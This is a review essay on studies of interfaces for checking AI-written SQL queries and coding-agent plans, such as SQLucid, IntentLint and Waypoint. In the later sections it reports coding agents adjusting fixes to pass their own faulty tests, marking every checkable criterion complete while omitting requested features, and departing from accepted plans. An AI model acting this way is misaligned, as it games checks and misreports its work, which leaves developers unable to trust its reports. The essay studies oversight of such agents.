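*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of helping people repair a query. DIY, a system from 2021, shows the steps of the query with their results on a small sample of the data, and lets users replace a wrong column or value from a drop-down menu. SQLVis draws the query as a graph of tables and columns. MISP gives users multiple-choice questions about the parts of the query in which the model has low confidence, such as which column the user means.

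Each of the 26 participants had 45 minutes to repair as many queries as possible. All of the queries were wrong, and the software assigned each one at random to DIY, SQLVis, MISP or plain SQL editing.

| | Correct repairs | Average time for a correct repair | People who found it most useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the SQL directly | 55% | 110 seconds | 7 |
| DIY (steps) | 56% | 111 seconds | 13 |
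| SQLVis (graph) | 60% | 116 seconds | 5 |
| MISP (dialogue) | 53% | 129 seconds | 1 |

The differences in accuracy (p = 0.82) and time (p = 0.52) were not statistically significant. Half of the participants liked the steps best, but they repaired about as many queries without the steps.

The comparison may hide a benefit of the help because Ning and colleagues counted a query under direct editing if someone ignored the help and edited the SQL. This happened with about a quarter of the DIY and SQLVis queries and more than half of the MISP queries. People probably ignored the help most often when the error was obvious, which would make direct editing look better than it was. Experts used the steps for only about half of the queries where they were available, and one said that most errors "can be found at first glance".

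Most participants said DIY helped them find errors, but half said it didn't help them repair any. They could use its menu to replace a wrong column, but had to edit the SQL themselves to add a missing condition or a join. They also got little help checking whether their repair had worked.

### SQLucid and steps that users can rewrite

*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets users repair a SQL query by editing its steps. They can rewrite any step in ordinary language, add one or delete one, and a model then changes the SQL to match. When a user points at a column name in a step, the interface highlights that column in the database. When the user clicks a step's number, it shows the result up to that point, using the full database and not a sample.

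The paper gives the example of a social scientist who asks which airport has the most flights to the top destination in the first quarter of 2022. SQLucid splits the question into one query that finds the destination and another that finds the airport. One step reads "Keep the records where month is January". The scientist notices the error, changes the month to January through March, and adds a step for the year.

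The scientist is then convinced that the result is right, but it may not be. The steps for the airport query contain no dates, so the query counts flights from all years. The question probably meant flights in early 2022, so the answer could be the wrong airport. The missing dates were harder to notice than the wrong month, even in an example written to show how the tool works.

Tian and colleagues compared SQLucid with DIY and MISP in a study of 30 university students, half of whom had never used SQL. Each student had ten minutes per tool to attempt eight tasks. All three tools used the same text-to-SQL model, whose first query was right about half the time.

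| | SQLucid | DIY | MISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished, out of 8 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Finished tasks that were correct | 85% | 67% | 56% |
| Correct answers, out of 8 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 6.4 | 5.3 | 3.8 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of w, the share of wrong proposals that users accept. If half of the finished tasks began with a wrong query and no user broke a correct one, users accepted about 30% of the wrong queries with SQLucid, 66% with DIY and 88% with MISP. That would be a large improvement for SQLucid, though these percentages may include users who noticed an error but gave up on fixing it.

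### Why SQLucid did better than the earlier systems

Tian and colleagues showed that SQLucid beats DIY and MISP, which had earlier done no better than editing the SQL by hand. This contradicts the earlier result less than it seems to, because Tian and colleagues didn't test direct editing, and nobody else has compared it with SQLucid. SQLucid's advantage is probably real for people who can't read SQL, since direct editing isn't much of an option for them.

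The comparison also put MISP at a disadvantage, because MISP showed its queries without explanation and asked users to confirm that the queries were correct, which someone who has never seen SQL can't do.

Ning and colleagues suggest their interfaces did badly because the errors were harder than in earlier tests. But the SQLucid tasks came from the same benchmark, Spider, and included an "extra hard" level that Ning and colleagues left out. Ipeirotis and Zheng argue instead that such interfaces help when they make the query easier to check.

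A smaller experiment with SQLucid suggests that the freedom to rewrite steps mattered more than the highlighting and intermediate results. Eight people used versions with and without those two features. With only the editable text, 81.6% of their finished tasks were correct, compared with 84.3% with all the features. The extra features made people more confident and faster (they finished 6.4 tasks instead of 4.9), but hardly more accurate. DIY also shows steps and intermediate results, yet its users reached only 67% accuracy. The two tools were tested on different people, and one group was tiny, but the comparison fits what DIY's users said about finding errors they couldn't fix.

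### How people check SQL with a current model

The models in these experiments are old, and people now often debug SQL in an ordinary chat. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people complex queries that ran but returned wrong results. Half had less than a year's experience with SQL. Participants could use ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 on three of their four tasks.

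Participants finished 32 of the 43 tasks they attempted with ChatGPT, and 23 of those answers were correct, so more than a quarter of the queries they considered finished were wrong. GPT-5.4 alone was correct 90–100% of the time when the researchers asked it to debug the same queries. Participants had the full query, the task requirements and the schema, but included all three in only five of their 60 prompts about SQL. It's unclear whether leaving information out made their answers worse, because adding the schema sometimes lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy in the researchers' tests. Some participants seemed to withhold information so that ChatGPT wouldn't solve the whole task for them.

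Thirteen of the 16 participants traced a corrected query clause by clause, and 13 ran one to see its output. Only five looked at intermediate results, and three compared individual rows with the requirements. The median checking time was 1.3 minutes per task. An interface like SQLucid would make some of these checks quicker because it can show the result of each step with one click.

### Checking the request before the assistant acts

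*IntentLint* (Feng, Zhao and Crisan, 2026) checks the user's request for problems before the assistant writes any code. It is designed for teams that share a notebook, where a request can easily conflict with a colleague's earlier choice. The team keeps a list of rules in plain language. The system comes with ten rules, including one that requires users to specify the data in each request.

Suppose an analyst types "add correlation analysis of all the variables". IntentLint uses a language model to compare this request with the rules and the notebook. It warns that "all the variables" is ambiguous and suggests a version that names particular variables from the notebook. The analyst can accept the new wording, change it or send the original. IntentLint also proposes a new rule for correlation analyses, based on a general rule about specifying statistical methods. If the analyst accepts the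 new rule, the system checks later requests against it, including those from colleagues.

Feng and colleagues tested IntentLint with 16 people, who each spent 20 minutes on one analysis with it and 20 minutes on another with GitHub Copilot. The participants revised their prompts 75 times with IntentLint and 40 times with Copilot. Their median rating of whether the system identified potential problems accurately was 7 out of 7 for IntentLint and 2 for Copilot. The researchers were studying people's experience and didn't measure whether the analyses were better.

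Some warnings were false alarms, for example when two unrelated parts of a notebook used the same variable name. Sessions averaged 22 warnings, so users could start to ignore them, as many developers ignore permission prompts.

A participant who came to trust the code could decide that "the generated responses look good by just looking at these panels and warnings". This is worrying because IntentLint checks the request, not the code, and the assistant can still misread a clear request.

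Before building IntentLint, Feng and colleagues asked five analysts what they wanted to see in a shared notebook. The analysts wanted facts to come before the AI's inferences and be clearly distinguished from them. In the correlation example, the column names are facts, while the assistant's guess about which ones the analyst cares about is an inference. The distinction seems sensible because a user can check a fact against the data but has to think about an inference. The evaluation didn't test whether the distinction helps people catch errors.

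### One request in each interface

Suppose a manager at the online shop asks for the average order value in November. The shop completed 1,000 orders worth $54,000 and refunded $4,000. The amount is blank for 100 of these orders because the customers paid with vouchers. The finance department counts those orders as $0 and subtracts refunds, so it expects an average of ($54,000 − $4,000) / 1,000 = $50.

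The assistant chooses the table of completed orders and writes `AVG(amount)`. This SQL function skips blank values, so the database divides $54,000 by 900 and returns $60.

The assistant has decided which table to use, how to treat blank amounts, and whether order value includes refunds. The table below shows where a user could see each decision. It is based on how the interfaces work, and nobody has tested them on this request.

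| | Choice of table | Blank amounts | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phasewise | The user chooses the data first | An assumption beside a summary of the column | An assumption about the output, if the AI thinks of it |
| Stepwise | The user chooses the data first | An assumption in one of the steps | Only if a step mentions them |
| DIY | Named in a step | Only if the sample contains blanks | Not shown |
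| SQLucid | Named in a step and highlighted | Visible in the intermediate results | Not shown |
| MISP | A question, if the model is unsure | Not shown | A question, if the model is unsure which column to use |
| IntentLint | A warning, if the request doesn't name the data | A warning, if the team has a rule about blanks | A warning, if the team has a rule about refunds |

SQLucid would show a step like "Return the average amount", which describes the query accurately but doesn't show that the average leaves out 100 orders. To notice this, the user would have to look at the rows and know how SQL treats blanks. Phasewise is more likely to expose this decision because it lists assumptions about each column, but a language model writes these assumptions, and the code may not follow them. SQLucid translates the finished SQL by fixed rules, so its steps always match the query.

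The decision about how to handle refunds is the hardest to see. None of these interfaces reliably shows it unless the AI has identified refunds as an issue or a colleague has already saved the company's definition.

### When steps help and when they only add reading

Users can spot an error in a step when the step states the decision and they have something to compare it with. For example, a user who asked about "the first quarter" can easily see that "Month is January" is wrong. Clear steps also seemed to help marketing staff notice that an AI had tested only one price. A step that only sounds right doesn't help, even if the reader is an expert. While trying SQLucid on 100 tasks, one of its own designers searched for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database used "France". A list of the values in that column would have exposed the mistake.

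Showing the steps mostly gives users more to read when they can already see the error in the SQL, as many experts can, or when the analysis decision has little effect on the answer. Reading the steps also takes time on every correct query, which may not be worthwhile when the user needs only a rough figure.

Small choices can matter, but asking users about every one would overburden them, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found with agents that operate a computer. They recommend drawing users' attention to the choices that the request left open. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) describes an interface that could show which of those choices matter. It sorts the results of several versions of an analysis from smallest to largest and shows the choices behind each result.

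For the shop, the four combinations of ways to handle blanks and refunds would give averages of $50, $54, about $56 and $60. The manager would see that both choices change the answer and could ask the finance department which ones it uses. This works only if the assistant identifies the handling of refunds as a choice. It doesn't have to identify the blanks, because ordinary software can count them and print "100 of 1,000 orders have no amount" beside the average.

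## Waypoint: a plan that developers can question and edit

Plans for software changes depend on hidden assumptions too. Waypoint, an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor, lists these assumptions so that developers can question them before the agent writes code. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen describe the interviews that led to this design and an experiment comparing the extension with the plan modes of Claude Code and Codex.

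### How an agent explores a repository

Suppose a developer asks for a trash folder in a bookmark app, so that users can restore deleted bookmarks. In plan mode, the agent first looks for the files that delete and display bookmarks. It reads neighbouring components to see how the project builds its screens, searches for code that depends on the parts it might change, and runs terminal commands to trace how data passes between the interface and the database. Deleted bookmarks shouldn't turn up in searches, so the agent also has to find the search code, even if the developer didn't mention it. It then drafts a plan that lists the files to change and describes the changes.

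Codex can also ask clarifying questions at this stage, according to OpenAI's *Best practices*. Smith's *Introducing Plan Mode* explains that the code editor Cursor saves the plan as an editable text file with file paths and code references. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a plan mode for data work that lets the agent run read-only SQL queries. An agent planning the online shop's revenue query could therefore count the refunds per order before it proposes the join.

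In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, Armin Ronacher (2025) found that plan mode was mostly a short prompt with instructions to edit only the plan. The agent still had its tools for editing files. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the software now blocks edits until the user approves the plan, unless the session allows the agent to bypass permissions.

When auto mode is available, the first option for approving a plan also turns on auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions so the developer doesn't have to. The plan can therefore be the last thing the developer approves before the code is finished.

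### Whether plans help, and whether agents follow them

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 16,991 runs of SWE-agent, a research coding agent, on issues from real GitHub projects. They tested four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The standard plan was the same for every issue:

1. Find the relevant code.
2. Write a test that reproduces the bug.
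3. Fix the code.
4. Run tests to check the fix.

Other versions left out a step of the plan, added one, changed the order of the steps or repeated the plan every five actions. One version gave the agent no plan.

On the main set of 500 issues, the agents resolved between 38% and 65% with the standard plan, depending on the model. All four models did worse without a plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini but large for DeepSeek-R1.

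Overall, the models did worse with a plan that was missing a step than with no plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan left out the final check, which normally helps it find and correct its own bad fixes. DeepSeek-R1's performance dropped sharply when the plan left out the reproduction test, because the model wrote commands in the wrong format in 349 runs, which eventually ended them. The same fault appeared in 413 runs when the plan asked for a closing summary. The finding that poor plans are worse than none therefore partly reflects how easily DeepSeek-R1 made formatting errors.

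Even the standard plan sometimes misled the agents. Each model consistently resolved between 4 and 16 issues only when it had no plan. With the plan, it wrote a faulty reproduction test and kept changing its fix to satisfy that test.

To measure how closely agents followed the plan, Liu and colleagues combined three scores:

PC = (PPC · POC · PPF)^(1/3)

where:

- PPC is the share of the planned steps that the agent took
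- POC is the share of the planned steps that it took in the right order
- PPF is the number of planned steps divided by that number plus the kinds of unplanned step the agent added.

An agent that finds the code, changes it and stops skips two of the four steps. Its PPC and POC are both 0.5 and its PPF is 1, so it scores 0.63. With the standard plan, average scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.92, depending on the model and whether the agent resolved the issue.

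With Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, the agent followed the plan significantly more closely on issues it resolved than on those it didn't. The other two models showed no clear relationship between following the plan and resolving the issue. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy issues and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, so departing from a plan can be sensible. Repeating the plan every five actions improved results for all four models.

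*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) found "behavioral drift" in 78% of ordinary runs on one set of issues and 86% on a harder set. But it reported that the unplanned actions in successful runs seemed productive.

A plan is therefore an unreliable record of what the agent did. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* nevertheless wrote a series of specifications to produce tasks that the model could "blindly follow". Those tasks were far more specific than four general steps, and agents may follow specific plans more or less closely than general ones.

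### Why developers skim plans

Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners from their own professional networks. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or simply let them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. Ten interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the practitioners' reasons may help explain why Atlassian's engineers approved 82% of plans while rating many of them poorly.

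Developers often accepted a plan because they could undo the work or expected to check the code later. One developer spent less than five minutes on a plan but then inspected the code line by line.

Another interviewee, who read at most one page of any plan, once skipped a section that would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. If such sections take two minutes each to read, reading them all saves time on average when more than one in 15 prevents a 30-minute loss.

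Others rely on the plan instead of the code. One interviewee barely reviewed finished code because "I already saw it in the markdown", meaning the plan file. Either habit can work if the developer does the other check properly. The danger is that a developer skims both, the plan because a code review will follow and the code because they've already seen the plan.

Repeated requests for confirmation had trained one person to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" instead of discussing the plan.

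Reading more carefully wouldn't always have helped. Interviewees often checked whether the agent had understood the request, but not whether its proposal would work. One agent proposed a dependency that a network restriction made impossible, and that restriction was documented only deep in another team's wiki. Another interviewee said some constraints exist only "in someone's head".

Correcting a plan through chat was also awkward. One plan had several numbered lists that each started at 1, so a request to change "step 3" could have meant more than one step. One interviewee had started writing comments into the plan file and telling the agent to "check my comments".

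### What a Waypoint plan shows

Waypoint gives the coding agent instructions for researching and writing a plan, then displays the plan in the developer's editor. The plan opens with the expected result and what the task excludes, then lists what the agent inspected and which sources it couldn't reach. If the agent had listed the other team's wiki as out of reach, somebody might have thought to look there, but an agent can only list sources it knows exist.

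The plan then lists the important assumptions and labels each with its basis. The invented examples below apply the four labels to the online shop's revenue query. The experiment didn't test Waypoint on data work.

| Basis | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence in the repository | The refunds table has an order number, according to the schema file |
| A named outside source | Revenue excludes refunds, according to the finance department's guide |
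| A check the agent will make later | Each order has at most one refund, and the agent will count them before the join |
| None | Each order has at most one refund, and if this is wrong, the total will be too high |

If the repository doesn't support an assumption, the agent must either plan a check or state what would happen if the assumption were false. In the last row, the stated consequence gives the analyst a reason to check.

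For each important decision, the plan gives the chosen approach, the reason and the alternatives the agent rejected. The agent can flag decisions that, for example, depart from the request or affect security. By contrast, the Claude Code prompt that Ronacher examined had the agent include "only your recommended approach, not all alternatives".

Leaving out alternatives makes a plan quicker to read, but it can hide that there was a choice. In the bookmark app, the agent could mark deleted bookmarks in the existing table or move them to a separate one. If it marks them, every part of the program that lists bookmarks must exclude the marked ones. A developer who sees only that approach may not realize that moving them would avoid this work.

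Each phase of a Waypoint plan ends with yes-or-no criteria. The agent checks some of them by running a named command or test and comparing the outcome with the expected result. Others need a person's judgement, such as whether a layout looks right, and the agent is not allowed to mark those as complete.

The plan hides code-level instructions in sections that the developer can expand, while the agent receives the full text. This makes the plan shorter to read, but the agent decides what to hide and could hide an important choice.

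Before finishing, the agent rereads its draft for unstated assumptions. This probably finds some, but the agent may overlook the same assumption twice.

The developer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or decision, edit the text, and add or remove criteria. The agent then writes a new version that takes all of this into account.

Waypoint keeps every version of a plan in the repository with its comments, so a colleague can later find out why the team chose an approach. Few projects seem to do this. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) screened 36,710 repositories and found plan files in only ten of them, 85 files in total. However, it searched only the folders where particular coding tools keep their plans.

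### Why unchallenged assumptions count as accepted

Developers can reject an assumption in Waypoint, which treats every assumption and decision they leave alone as accepted. Felder and colleagues chose this rule because requiring developers to confirm each one could bring back the rubber-stamping that interviewees described. A plan with 12 assumptions would require 12 clicks, which would add no checking if developers clicked without reading.

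The drawback is that the saved plan doesn't show which accepted assumptions the developer agreed with and which they didn't read. Suppose a developer reads four of the 12 assumptions, agrees with three and rejects one. Waypoint counts the other 11 as accepted, although the developer considered only three of them. A colleague who opens the plan months later could easily believe that someone checked all 11. In the earlier formula, w is 100% for any wrong assumption that the developer doesn't read.

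Compulsory questions like those in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment would avoid this problem. Waypoint could limit them to assumptions that lack evidence and would cause serious problems if wrong, since it already prompts the agent for most of the information needed to identify these.

During the experiment, the extension also recorded how long each section of a plan was on the screen. It could use this data to mark assumptions that the developer never displayed, though a developer may display an assumption without reading it.

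### Sixteen people review plans with and without Waypoint

The experiment had 16 participants, 14 of whom had five years of experience or less. Each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with ordinary plan mode. Eight used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, and eight used Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Participants planned two features, a trash folder and a way to arrange bookmarks by hand, for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager whose code none of them knew. They worked on each plan until they believed an agent could carry it out reliably on its own.

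Review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it (p = 0.001), including the agent's time for revisions. Participants requested 21 rounds of revision in each condition, but they raised more points with Waypoint:

| Purpose | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for tests, completion criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Correct or add required behaviour | 15 | 7 |
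| Choose how to build something | 6 | 7 |
| Ask for clarification | 17 | 11 |
| Ask for more detail | 8 | 3 |
| Change the plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
| Direct the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
| Approve part of the plan | 8 | 0 |
| **Total** | **83** | **54** |

With Waypoint, participants paid more attention to what the software should do and how to test it, and less to the plan's layout. The format probably encouraged this, because it already organized the plan for them and showed completion criteria they could change.

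The extra time may also explain part of the increase. Participants raised a point about every 3.5 minutes with Waypoint and every 2.4 minutes without it, so they weren't working through the plan any faster. A fairer comparison would encourage people in ordinary plan mode to spend 18 minutes on the review too.

Participants could raise a point without catching a mistake in the plan. For example, one asked for deleted bookmarks to stay in the trash for 30 days, with the number of days remaining shown. This was a useful addition, but the plan wasn't wrong without it. In seven of the 32 sessions, participants raised no points.

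### What the agents did with the accepted plans

Felder and colleagues had the agents carry out all 32 accepted plans without human help. They then traced 51 commitments, meaning participants' requests about behaviour, implementation or testing that the accepted plans included. The agents followed 31 of 33 commitments (94%) with Waypoint and 11 of 18 (61%) with ordinary plan mode.

Six of the seven missed commitments in ordinary plans were about tests, a final check or delivering the work in stages. Waypoint tells the agent to run each check and record the evidence, so its advantage may come more from those instructions than from better review. The commitments also came from only 13 people and differed between the two conditions, so the percentages are rough.

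Some departures from the plan would be hard to spot without reading the code. One participant wanted to avoid changing 83 places in the program separately, and the ordinary plan included one shared module for this purpose. The agent created the module but used it in only one place, then added separate filters across 34 files.

With Waypoint, an agent built the server part of a feature but left out the restore interface that a participant had requested. Yet across all the Waypoint runs, agents marked all 161 criteria they were allowed to check as complete. So even when every criterion is marked complete, the agent may not have done everything the developer asked.

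| Average per run | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases the agent added | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| Time to carry out the plan | 21.7 minutes | 15.0 minutes |
| Cost of carrying it out | $4.15 | $3.29 |

The extra tests are a benefit, but the biggest drawback is probably the time developers spend. Waypoint adds 9.8 minutes of review and revision per plan. If that prevented one more mistake in every ten plans, each of those mistakes would have to take up more than 98 minutes for the review to save time overall. That is plausible for a large feature but not for most small fixes. One participant would use Waypoint for a new feature and ordinary plan mode for a small bug fix.

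### Why the experiment can't show less over-reliance

The agents also built the features 16 times without a plan. All 48 implementations passed every test of the required behaviour (15 tests for the trash folder and 13 for arranging bookmarks). Neither Waypoint nor planning itself made a difference on these tests.

The tests covered the database and server but not what users see on the screen. One agent working from an ordinary plan passed all of them, even though it stopped after the server part and left out the planned web and mobile changes. Its code also failed an automatic check for mismatched data types. Better plans could therefore have improved the software in ways the tests missed.

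Felder and colleagues also didn't plant any faults, so the experiment gives no estimate of w, the share of wrong proposals that people accept. Some plans probably contained bad assumptions, but nobody knows which ones or how many of them participants accepted. The 29 extra points that participants raised with Waypoint could include many real problems or hardly any.

### More confidence without more measured understanding

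After each session, participants rated statements from 1 to 5:

| | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| In control of the review | 4.13 | 3.25 |
| Able to judge the plan's assumptions | 3.81 | 3.13 |
| Trusted the planning tool | 3.81 | 3.25 |
| Would let the agent carry out the plan | 3.88 | 3.38 |

Each of the four differences was statistically significant when tested on its own. But the questionnaire had many items, and the evidence that participants were more willing to let the agent proceed is fairly weak (p = 0.035).

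Participants took a three-question quiz from memory to test their understanding, and their scores didn't differ significantly between the tools. Their ratings of how well they understood the plan's changes and the reasons for them didn't differ significantly either. But when they compared the tools directly, 15 of 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do.

The extra confidence could be justified. Participants had added tests and corrected requirements, which may have improved their plans. The agents later followed more of the commitments in Waypoint plans, which also suggests that these plans deserved more trust. However, participants gave their ratings before the agents wrote any code, so they couldn't have based their confidence on that result.

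Waypoint could also create a new form of over-reliance. The agent labels the evidence and chooses which rejected alternatives to show, but these details make a plan look as though someone has checked it. In He and colleagues' experiment, people trusted flawed plans as often as good ones, even though the plans had none of this supporting detail. A developer could also correct three assumptions, feel in control, and overlook a fourth.

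Felder and colleagues reply that users may not need to understand the whole codebase. They should be able to judge the scope, assumptions and evidence of the plan they are approving, and approve it again if these change. The researchers call this "justified delegation".

This is a sensible standard, but the quiz was a poor test of it. Only one of the three questions was about the participant's own plan, and the other two were about the repository. With so few questions and only 16 participants, the quiz could also have missed a moderate improvement.

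But the experiment didn't measure whether participants met the standard. They said they could judge assumptions better, but nobody checked whether their judgments were correct. Judging an assumption can also require knowledge of the wider system. A developer can open the cited file and confirm that it supports the agent's claim, but still not know about the network restriction that makes the plan impossible.

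A follow-up could give people sound and flawed plans in both formats and ask whether they would let the agent proceed. If Waypoint made people more willing to approve the sound plans and less willing to approve the flawed ones, their confidence would be justified. If it made them more willing to approve both, it would increase over-reliance. Some of the flaws should come from assumptions that the agent failed to list, because Waypoint gives developers nothing to click on for those assumptions.
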